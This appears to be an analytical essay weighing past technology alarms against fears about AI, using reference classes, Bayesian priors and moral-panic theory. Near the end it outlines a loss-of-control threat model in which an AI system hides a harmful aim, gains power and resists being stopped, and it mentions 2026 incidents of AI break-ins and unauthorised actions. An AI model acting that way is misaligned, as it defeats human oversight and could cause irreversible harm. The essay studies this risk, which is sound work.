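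The Y2K bug was real, and it caused some failures in systems that engineers had missed. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave 154 of them incorrect estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. But countries such as Italy and South Korea, which had done much less to prepare, also had few serious problems. They may have relied less on old software, and they benefited from repairs that international suppliers made for all their customers. Even so, their experience suggests that some of the spending elsewhere was unnecessary.

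The engineers' warning about Y2K led people to avert harm, but some members of the public still expected planes to fall from the sky at midnight, long after governments were confident that they would not. A dataset that recorded Y2K as a single case would misclassify one of these two alarms.

### Whether past alarms predicted extinction

Most of the alarms in these counts concerned limited harms, whereas some people fear that AI could kill everyone. People who have searched for past fears that trains or electricity would end the world haven't found any, although the investor Sarah Guo has said that people once considered everything from trains to electricity the end of the world. Her claim would mean that predictions of extinction have a long record of failure.

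People feared that trains would harm passengers' sanity. New Yorkers protested against overhead electric wires after a current killed a lineman, John Feeks, in full view of the street in 1889. Both fears were about local harm, and the fear of the wires was justified.

A few alarms did involve the end of the world. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because he thought it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists had studied the possibility and agreed that there was no danger. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire and calculated that it could not. In both cases the experts ruled out catastrophe beforehand, but AI researchers have not agreed that it can be ruled out for AI.

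Palladium's April 2026 essay *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* gives a history more favourable to the sceptics. It argues that ever since the First World War, large parts of the public and many respected experts have expected technology to destroy civilisation. Thinkers first describe how some danger could, at its most extreme, cause collapse. Some of them then argue, less rigorously, that it will happen soon, and activists and journalists drop the qualifications. When nothing has happened after 20 or 30 years, people lose interest and turn to a new predicted apocalypse.

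These predictions are better evidence than a list of complaints about trains, because serious people made them. Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told parliament in 1932 that European civilisation would be "wiped out" in the next war. But many of the predictions either haven't had a proper test or partly came true.

| Prediction | What has happened so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
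| Bombing would wipe out European civilisation in the next war | The Second World War killed about 7 percent of Europe's population, and bombing devastated many cities | Exaggerated |
| A nuclear war would end civilisation or kill everyone | Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 | Untested |
| Overpopulation would cause mass starvation in the 1970s | Food production grew faster than population | False |
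| Pollution would make the world uninhabitable | Rich countries required industry to clean up | Partly averted |

The nuclear predictions were mostly about what would happen if the great powers fought a nuclear war, so the absence of such a war is not a good objection to them. The Palladium essay points out that in 1950 Szilard popularised the idea of cobalt bombs that would cover the Earth in deadly fallout. Nobody built them, and the essay makes a good technical objection that winds would have spread the fallout too unevenly to kill everyone.

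The essay also says that evidence from large fires has undermined the theory of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. Some climate scientists still take the theory seriously. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that more than five billion people could starve after a war between the United States and Russia.

The essay has a stronger case against *The Population Bomb* (1968), in which the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted mass starvation within a decade. But it is too quick to dismiss *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which warned that growth would run into limits within 100 years, a deadline that hasn't passed. The essay notes that most wealthy countries ordered industry to reduce pollution during the 1970s, and that manufacturers replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. It treats these responses as proof that the fears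 were misplaced, but they are also examples of people reducing a harm after a warning.

Fear of nanotechnology may be the closest parallel to fear of AI. Around 2005, some campaigners expected factories built from molecules within about ten years and wanted a single international body to control them. Others worried about "grey goo", tiny self-copying machines that would consume everything on Earth. Engineers never came close to building such machines because the physical obstacles were far greater than enthusiasts had thought. The campaigners were wrong about the date, but their warnings about the danger were never tested.

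Predictions of imminent collapse have a poor record, and a forecaster who says that AI will destroy humanity within a few years should expect readers to remember that record. Predictions of extinction are much rarer, and most depended on a war that never happened or a machine that nobody built. According to the essay, however, technology has become more destructive since 1918, and people should judge each prediction on its technical merits.

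### How the choice of class changes the answer

Past cases can still give a rough starting estimate of the risk from AI, but the estimate depends heavily on which cases are chosen. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected dozens of reference classes for artificial general intelligence (AGI) with superhuman abilities. Depending on how one selects and combines them, they imply a chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 that such a system will cause human extinction by 2070. The table shows his weighted average over a 50-year period for several groups of cases.

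| Reference class | What he measured | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| New species with superior abilities | Share of other species driven to extinction | 6.7 |
| Threatening inventions | Estimated chance of human extinction | 3.9 |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3 |
| AI systems up to about 2022 | Extrapolated chance of killing 8 billion people | 0.07 |
| Asteroids, pandemics and other known threats | Estimated chance of human extinction | 0.005 |

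Some of these comparisons are weak. A faulty car part is very different from the end of humanity. Freitas-Groff considered the record of AI accidents nearly useless because so few people had died in them. He gave the most weight to new species, since many people already compare humans facing a smarter machine with animals facing humans.

Even that class can produce very different estimates, depending on which species count as intelligent. About half of all species of large animals died out shortly after humans arrived, so if humans are the only relevant case, the starting estimate is 50 percent. But humans are one of eight living species of great ape, and the other seven have caused no known extinctions, so the average for a great ape is about 6 percent. Averaged over roughly 450 species of primate, it falls to 0.1 percent.

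The result also depends on how the estimates are averaged. The arithmetic mean of his 50-year estimates, which the largest values dominate, is almost 4 percent, while the geometric mean, which gives very small values much more influence, is 0.03 percent. Critics call this sort of dispute "reference-class tennis" because each side can answer one class of cases with another.

### The estimate from past inventions

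The class of threatening inventions comes closest to the usual historical argument. It is used to estimate how likely the next such invention is to cause extinction, given that none of the earlier ones has. That record can't prove that the chance is zero.

Freitas-Groff started with a prior, a description of how plausible each possible risk is before one looks at the record. He used a distribution called Beta(0.5, 0.5), which puts the most weight on risks close to 0 or 100 percent and has an average of 50 percent. The average of any Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution is *a* / (*a* + *b*). Each invention that doesn't cause extinction adds 1 to *b*, so after *n* safe inventions the distribution is Beta(0.5, 0.5 + *n*), and its average is:

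0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 + *n*) = 0.5 / (*n* + 1)

If there have been 7 threatening inventions, the estimate for the next one is 0.5 / 8, or about 6 percent. If there have been 80, it is 0.5 / 81, or about 0.6 percent. These estimates match the ends of the range Freitas-Groff reports for this class.

The tenfold difference comes entirely from how he decided which inventions seemed threatening. He got the larger number by counting every invention on a historical timeline that he could imagine leading to catastrophe. He got the smaller one by estimating how many past inventions would have looked threatening at the rate today's emerging technologies do.

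The result also depends on the prior. The next table shows the same calculation with two other priors, one that treats every level of risk as equally plausible and one that has an average risk of 1 percent.

| Prior | Average before any evidence | After 7 safe inventions | After 80 safe inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 11% | 1.2% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 6% | 0.6% |
| Beta(0.01, 0.99) | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

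Someone who starts out thinking extinction very unlikely will still think so afterwards. Freitas-Groff suggests treating his figure as roughly an upper bound, because it ignores other evidence, such as humans having already survived for hundreds of thousands of years.

A short record also can't rule out a large risk. If each of 7 inventions had carried a 48 percent chance of extinction, humanity would still have had about a 1 percent chance of surviving them all. With 80 inventions, a risk of 5.6 percent each would have left the same chance. The history of technology is therefore good evidence against the view that dangerous inventions usually kill everyone, but weak evidence against a risk of 1 or 2 percent per invention.

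### Why survivors always find a clean record

All these calculations rely on humanity's survival, the only outcome anyone could have observed. If people on each of 1,000 planets developed 7 dangerous inventions, each with a 10 percent risk of causing extinction, they would survive on about 478 planets. If the risk were 0.1 percent, they would survive on about 993. In either case, every surviving historian would find that none of the 7 inventions had caused extinction.

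Philosophers disagree about what such a historian should conclude. On one view, survival is still evidence of low risk, because survival was more likely if the inventions were safe. The Beta calculation assumes this. On another view, historians could only ever have found a clean record, so the record is not evidence about the risk either way. The estimate would then stay at the initial 50 percent, which reflects only the choice of prior.

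Survivorship bias doesn't hide smaller disasters, however. If inventions often killed a tenth of humanity by accident, the survivors would know about it. The absence of such accidents is some evidence against extinction, at least for technologies whose failures would vary in size. It is weaker evidence about a machine that might appear harmless until it was too powerful to stop. Survivorship bias also doesn't affect the record on novels, comic books and radio thrillers, because plenty of people would have been left to record the harm if the critics had been right.

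Freitas-Groff defends reference classes because they at least show what a person's estimate depends on. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1 in 10,000 has to think that AI resembles known threats such as asteroids more than it resembles the arrival of humans among other animals. He recommends starting with the figures and then adjusting them for what people know about AI itself.

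## Which features separate justified alarms from panics, and whether AI has them

The record of past alarms can provide a starting estimate of how likely a new alarm is to be justified, but each new alarm has its own features. For example, a warning might explain exactly how the harm will happen, or come from people who lose money by giving it. Such a feature is evidence that an alarm is justified if it is more common among justified alarms than among false ones.

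### How one feature changes the odds

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 alarm in 20 is justified, and that a certain feature occurs in 60 percent of justified alarms and 10 percent of false ones. Out of 1,000 alarms, 50 would be justified and 950 false. The feature would appear in 30 of the justified alarms and 95 of the false ones. Finding it would therefore raise the chance that an alarm is justified from 5 percent to 24 percent (30 out of 125). If the feature were missing, the chance would fall to about 2 percent.

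The size of the change depends on the ratio between the two rates, which is 6 here. A feature that occurred in 60 percent of both groups would not change the estimate. The change also depends on the starting rate. In Mazur's sample of health warnings, 58 percent were valid, and a warning with the same feature would have an 89 percent chance of being valid.

A second feature with the same ratio would raise the probability from 24 percent to 65 percent, but only if it were independent of the first, and features often occur together. For example, a chemist who understands a poison can usually explain how it does harm, so someone who counts expertise and a clear mechanism separately is partly counting the same evidence twice.

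Nobody has measured these rates for alarms in general, but Mazur came closest. According to Resources for the Future, he concluded that valid warnings usually looked different from mistaken ones "from their earliest moments". Warnings from scientists doing conventional work at orthodox institutions proved true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates. But all his cases had become public controversies. A review quoted by Routledge notes that no comparable study covers warnings that were "unheeded, unhyped, and later proved true", and those may have looked different.

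### Seven features in six cases

The table compares the main claims from six histories on seven features. The claims are that novels corrupted readers, that radio serials damaged children, that violent comics and games made children into criminals, that machines would leave society short of work, that leaded petrol would poison the public, and that social media harms teenagers' mental health. The entries are judgements, and some are debatable.

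| Feature | Novels | Radio serials | Comics and games | Automation | Leaded petrol | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome of the alarm | False | False | False | False so far | Justified | Disputed |
| Specific mechanism | Vague | Vague | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable early harm | No | No | No | To some workers | Yes | Small |
| Evidence strengthened as methods improved | Barely tested | Barely tested | No | No | Yes | Mixed |
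| Warners knew the technology | Some | Few | Few | Some | Yes | Some |
| Warners lost by warning | No | No | No | No | Some | A few |
| Irreversible harm feared | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Figures invented or inflated | Later | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly rhetoric | Disputed |

To tell a justified alarm from a panic, it is more useful to ask how many steps in the predicted chain of events people have already observed than whether someone has proposed a specific mechanism. Psychologists worked out a detailed model of how violent games might cause aggression, but the evidence for it still weakened. In the case of lead, doctors had already seen people poisoned by it, so the argument was about what dose was harmful.

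Expert endorsement also fails to separate justified alarms from panics. Fredric Wertham, who campaigned against comic books, was a psychiatrist, and a committee of medical experts found no good grounds for banning leaded petrol. Expert opinion is more informative when the expertise covers the disputed step in the argument. Norbert Wiener understood automatic control, but his forecast of mass unemployment depended on how employers and customers would respond to cheaper goods.

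Early harm is a better sign if it is the kind of harm people predicted. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists events that campaigners cited when demanding controls on a technology, and rates how relevant each was. The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 was highly relevant because scientists had predicted that certain chemicals would destroy ozone. After mad cow disease reached humans, opposition to genetically modified crops rose sharply in many European countries, although the disease had little to do with those crops. A shocking event can therefore strengthen an alarm without being good evidence for it, though AI Impacts cautions that it did not research every case thoroughly.

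Irreversibility is a reason to worry more about a harm at a given probability, but it doesn't affect whether the forecast is true. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million. It is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 1 percent. If people could undo most of the damage afterwards, reducing the loss to $10 million, the chance would have to be above 10 percent. But anyone can claim that a harm would be permanent, as critics of novels and games did.

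People who lose something by raising an alarm are probably sincere, but they can still be wrong. In 1844 some followers of the American preacher William Miller left their crops in the fields because they expected Christ to return that October. Sound warnings can also come from people with something to gain. The handloom weavers who petitioned Parliament, for example, were trying to protect their own pay.

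The feature that best separates justified alarms from panics is evidence that grows stronger as research methods improve. Better measurements revealed harm from lead at lower and lower levels, while better studies of video games found smaller and smaller effects. Two justified alarms that the table omits, about the ruin of particular groups of workers and the power of radio propaganda, also fit this pattern. But the stronger evidence may come too late to help. Herbert Needleman published his study of lead in children's teeth 54 years after the Washington conference on leaded petrol.

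This table can suggest features worth checking, but it can't prove that they separate justified alarms from panics. Only one of its five settled alarms was justified. A feature assigned to each case by coin flip would match all five outcomes one time in 32. With seven such features, the chance that at least one would match them all is about 20 percent.

### What exaggeration shows

Inflated figures are a standard sign of a panic. Critcher's *Moral Panic Analysis* (2008) lists exaggerated or fabricated statistics among Goode and Ben-Yehuda's indicators of disproportion, along with denying that other activities do as much harm. One of his examples is the American campaign over missing children in the 1980s, which claimed that 1.5 million children vanished or were abducted each year. The figure lost credibility after 1985, but strangers do sometimes abduct children. An inflated figure is a reason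 to lower an estimate of the harm, but seldom to zero.

In *Moral panics and disproportionality*, Goode (2008) uses the American reaction to LSD in the 1960s to illustrate more signs of a panic. Newspapers falsely reported that six young men had gone blind from staring at the sun while on the drug. In 1967 the journal *Science* published a weak study suggesting that LSD damaged chromosomes, and a careful refutation four years later received much less attention. Other signs are that people present rare outcomes as typical, use words such as "plague" and "epidemic", or propose laws that suspend constitutional rights.

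Goode also compares LSD with alcohol, which can cause delusions and harm unborn children but provoked far less outrage at the time. Comparing reactions to two known dangers partly answers the objection that nobody can say how much fear a danger deserves. But it doesn't show whether Americans feared LSD too much, alcohol too little, or both.

Some of these clues would have pointed to a panic over leaded petrol, because both the newspapers and Yandell Henderson used lurid language about it. The practical test is to discard the exaggerated claims and see what evidence remains. Very little remained of Wertham's case, but lead was still a known poison, and there was still a plan to spread it through every city.

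Heated language may now be an even weaker clue to whether an alarm is justified. *Social media and moral panics* argues that digital platforms make societies more prone to panic. If so, people will discuss justified alarms as heatedly as false ones.

The label "moral panic" can also mislead. The sociologist Garland observes that dismissing a reaction as merely a moral panic has become common in public debate, and that the appeal of doing so is obvious when the media exaggerate so much. *Conceptualizing Moral Panic through a Moral Economy of Harm* (Hier, 2002) cites a count of the term's uses in the British national press, which found 11 variations in 1989 and 89 by 1993. People have applied the term to subjects as different as football violence and surrogate mothers, so it is little help in judging whether a particular danger is real.

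### Moral panics and alarms about risk

In 2001 the sociologist Sheldon Ungar argued that many modern alarms no longer fit the idea of a moral panic. He drew on the theory of the "risk society", which holds that industrial societies increasingly worry about dangers they created themselves, such as nuclear accidents. *Taxonomies of anxiety* (Cavanagh, 2007) sets out Ungar's contrast between moral panics and these newer alarms. The last column of the table adds a comparison with alarm about AI.

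| | Moral panic | Risk-society alarm | Alarm about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the blame | A deviant group, or folk devil | Institutions pass it back and forth | Companies, governments and users |
| Who raises the alarm | Mostly officials and other powerful people | Often ordinary people and campaign groups | Company leaders, scientists and local protesters |
| What experts say | They offer a confident diagnosis | They contradict one another | They disagree, especially about extinction |
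| Can anyone judge disproportion? | Yes, by comparing concern with harm | No, because the harm lies in the future | For some worries |

Alarm about AI is therefore closer to Ungar's second type, though it has elements of both. Cavanagh found the same mixture in British fears about the internet between 1995 and 2000. Newspapers had a clear folk devil in the paedophile lurking in a chatroom, but they also blamed internet companies and foreign governments. Journalists raised the alarm first, followed by the police and then pressure groups. She concludes that moral panics and risk alarms are different ways of framing an anxiety, and that people can frame the same anxiety in both ways.

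Ungar's claim about disproportion is too strong, because we can compare a person's confidence in a forecast with the evidence available now. Before the Large Hadron Collider started running, for example, physicists could show that fears it would destroy the Earth were excessive. But Ungar is right that the absence of a disaster so far doesn't show that people have exaggerated a future risk.

His contrast also doesn't separate true alarms from false ones. The fear that overpopulation would cause mass starvation in the 1970s was about a future, man-made danger, and it was false.

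### Predictions that came true and values that changed

Every alarm combines a forecast of change with a judgement that the change would be bad. As with divorce, the forecast can come true while people stop sharing the judgement. algon33 applies this to many supposedly failed warnings, writing that books did make people worse at memorising long poems, coffee houses were breeding grounds for revolution, and television and the internet did weaken people's ability to read complex works. In algon33's view, the critics were "right" about the facts more often than their reputation suggests.

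The essay admits that these critics got many details wrong and often relied on a general mood of dread. It also considers the benefits of books, looms and coffee houses worth the losses. Even with those concessions, the argument has several weaknesses:

- It asserts some changes without evidence. Whether television damaged people's ability to read complex works is an empirical question, and an essay that settles it in one sentence proves little.
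- It scores the predictions generously. Someone who said that coffee houses would destroy society was wrong if they only gave some rebels a place to meet. Almost any alarm comes true if a much smaller harm of the same kind counts.
- A change that follows a new technology or law may have started earlier. Easier divorce, for example, may have been partly a result of changing attitudes to marriage.
- The examples mostly concern moral or cultural decline. People who live through such a change can decide that they like it, but nobody would be left to come round to human extinction.

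Later approval of a technology is also limited evidence. People who grew up with it may not know what they lost, and those it harmed may be dead. The cheap cloth that the weavers' great-grandchildren enjoyed did not compensate the weavers.

The argument is most useful for worries about AI and everyday habits. Suppose that in 30 years most people can't write a long letter without a chatbot's help. Critics who predict this today would have been right, but their grandchildren might find the complaint as quaint as one about forgotten poems. Historians would then call the episode a panic, although the forecast was accurate and the disagreement was about the value of writing.

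### Whether public caution is a bias

Public caution about AI can rest on a mistaken forecast, on a preference, or on both. People who favour faster AI development sometimes attribute this caution to status quo bias, the tendency to prefer the current state of things just because it is current. That may be true of some people, but only a mistake in reasoning should be called a bias. Someone who opposes chatbots in schools because of a false statistic should reconsider after learning the truth, but someone who wants children to struggle with their own essays, even if the grades come out the same, hasn't made a factual error.

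When pollsters ask whether AI is bad for society, people's answers reflect both their forecasts and their values, so the results can't show how much of the public's caution is mistaken. Pollsters could find this out by giving respondents accurate information about a harm they predicted and asking again. Those who change their minds had based their answer on the forecast.

In 2006, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed another check, the reversal test. Under this test, someone who thinks more of something would be bad must also say whether less of it would be good. If they say no, they must explain why the present amount is best. Half of Americans say that AI is good for them personally, so many of those who want less new AI probably don't want to lose the AI they already have.

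They may have a good explanation, since schools, courts and employers need time to adapt, and a government can lift a delay more easily than it can withdraw a technology everyone relies on. But if AI would speed up the discovery of a medicine, patients who need it will suffer or die while others wait for more evidence. A cautious public that ignored those patients would be making a mistake, though not necessarily out of attachment to the status quo.

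### Scoring the worries about AI

Luccioni and LaCroix describe anti-AI protest posters featuring killer robots, surveillance cameras and statistics about chatbots' water use. These are different alarms, so the next table gives separate scores for four AI worries.

| Feature | Minds and habits | Jobs | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific mechanism | For delusions, but vague for habits | Yes | Yes | For the early steps |
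| Measurable early harm | Individual cases | To some young workers, cause disputed | Yes, limited so far | Break-ins, later contained |
| Evidence strengthening | Too early to say | Mixed | Mixed | For unauthorised actions |
| Warners know the technology | Some | Yes, but often not labour markets | Yes | Yes, though they disagree |
| Warners lose by warning | Few | Few | Some | Some |
| Irreversible harm | For some users | For some careers | In a pandemic | Yes |
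| Invented or inflated figures | Rates often unknown | Some bold forecasts | Exaggeration about the 2024 elections | Probabilities are guesses |

The table is more useful for finding where each case is weak. Adding up the entries in each column would be misleading, because the features overlap and some are much stronger evidence than others.

Of the worries about AI, the one about minds and habits is most like the fear of novels and radio. A sceptic can say that heavy users of chatbots may have been lonely already, and that complaints about laziness reflect the tastes of people who learned to work without AI. If a product hurts someone, existing law may be enough. *Law Proofing the Future*, by the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson, argues that courts can apply old rules to new technology: "Fraud is still fraud. Harm is still harm." The best reply is that chatbots, unlike novels, respond to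 each user, and that the prediction about delusions was specific and seems to have come true for some patients. This supports the worry about vulnerable users much more than the claim that AI is weakening everyone's mind.

Sceptics of warnings about AI and jobs can point to two centuries in which new work eventually appeared, and to the fact that adjusting for education halves the employment gap among young Americans. They can also blame the press. *Dream machine* (2026), on the creative industries, contends that advertising rewards stories about catastrophic unemployment, while a report that AI cuts visual effects rendering time by 30 percent attracts little interest. Worried people can answer that no earlier machine could also learn the replacement jobs.

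The history of automation strongly supports the narrower warning that it can harm particular groups of workers. Whether AI causes a permanent shortage of work depends on abilities it may or may not acquire. Whether that shortage would be harmful also depends on who receives the income. Keynes, for example, looked forward to a 15-hour week.

**Misuse.** Sceptics argue that the warnings about GPT-2, election deepfakes and novices making biological weapons overestimated how many people want to misuse AI or how much it would help them. But newer models are more capable, chatbots have proved persuasive in experiments, and a single successful biological attack could kill a great many people.

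Precautions may also partly explain the low level of harm so far. The criminologist Jock Young made this point about fear of crime, as *Moral panic revisited* (2005) explains. Some people are rarely victims because they take elaborate steps to stay safe, so their low rate of victimization doesn't show that their fear is irrational. Filters that block dangerous biological requests could similarly be keeping recorded AI misuse low. Ordinary fraud and a pandemic also call for different responses, because courts can punish a fraudster and compensate victims but can't undo a pandemic.

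Sceptics' best argument against fears of losing control of AI is that it would take several steps. An AI system would have to pursue a harmful aim, hide it or act before anyone noticed, gain enough power to do great damage, resist every attempt to stop it, and keep that power. Nobody has seen a system do all five. If each step had a 50 percent chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be about 3 percent.

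Worried people can reply that a system that can manage the first steps might well manage the rest, so the later steps could be much more than 50 percent likely. There may also be several routes to the same disaster. The incidents of 2026 supported Steve Omohundro's account of the early steps, and a few of those giving the warning gave up money to speak freely. Even a 3 percent chance of permanently losing control would be an enormous risk.

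These features make the alarm about loss of control more credible than the alarms about novels or comics were. It is hard to say how much they should raise the estimated chance of disaster, because the starting estimate is uncertain. Freitas-Groff's estimates of the chance of extinction ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. If the features in the table were together six times as common in justified alarms as in false ones, the low estimate would rise to about 6 in 10,000 and the high one to about 55 percent.
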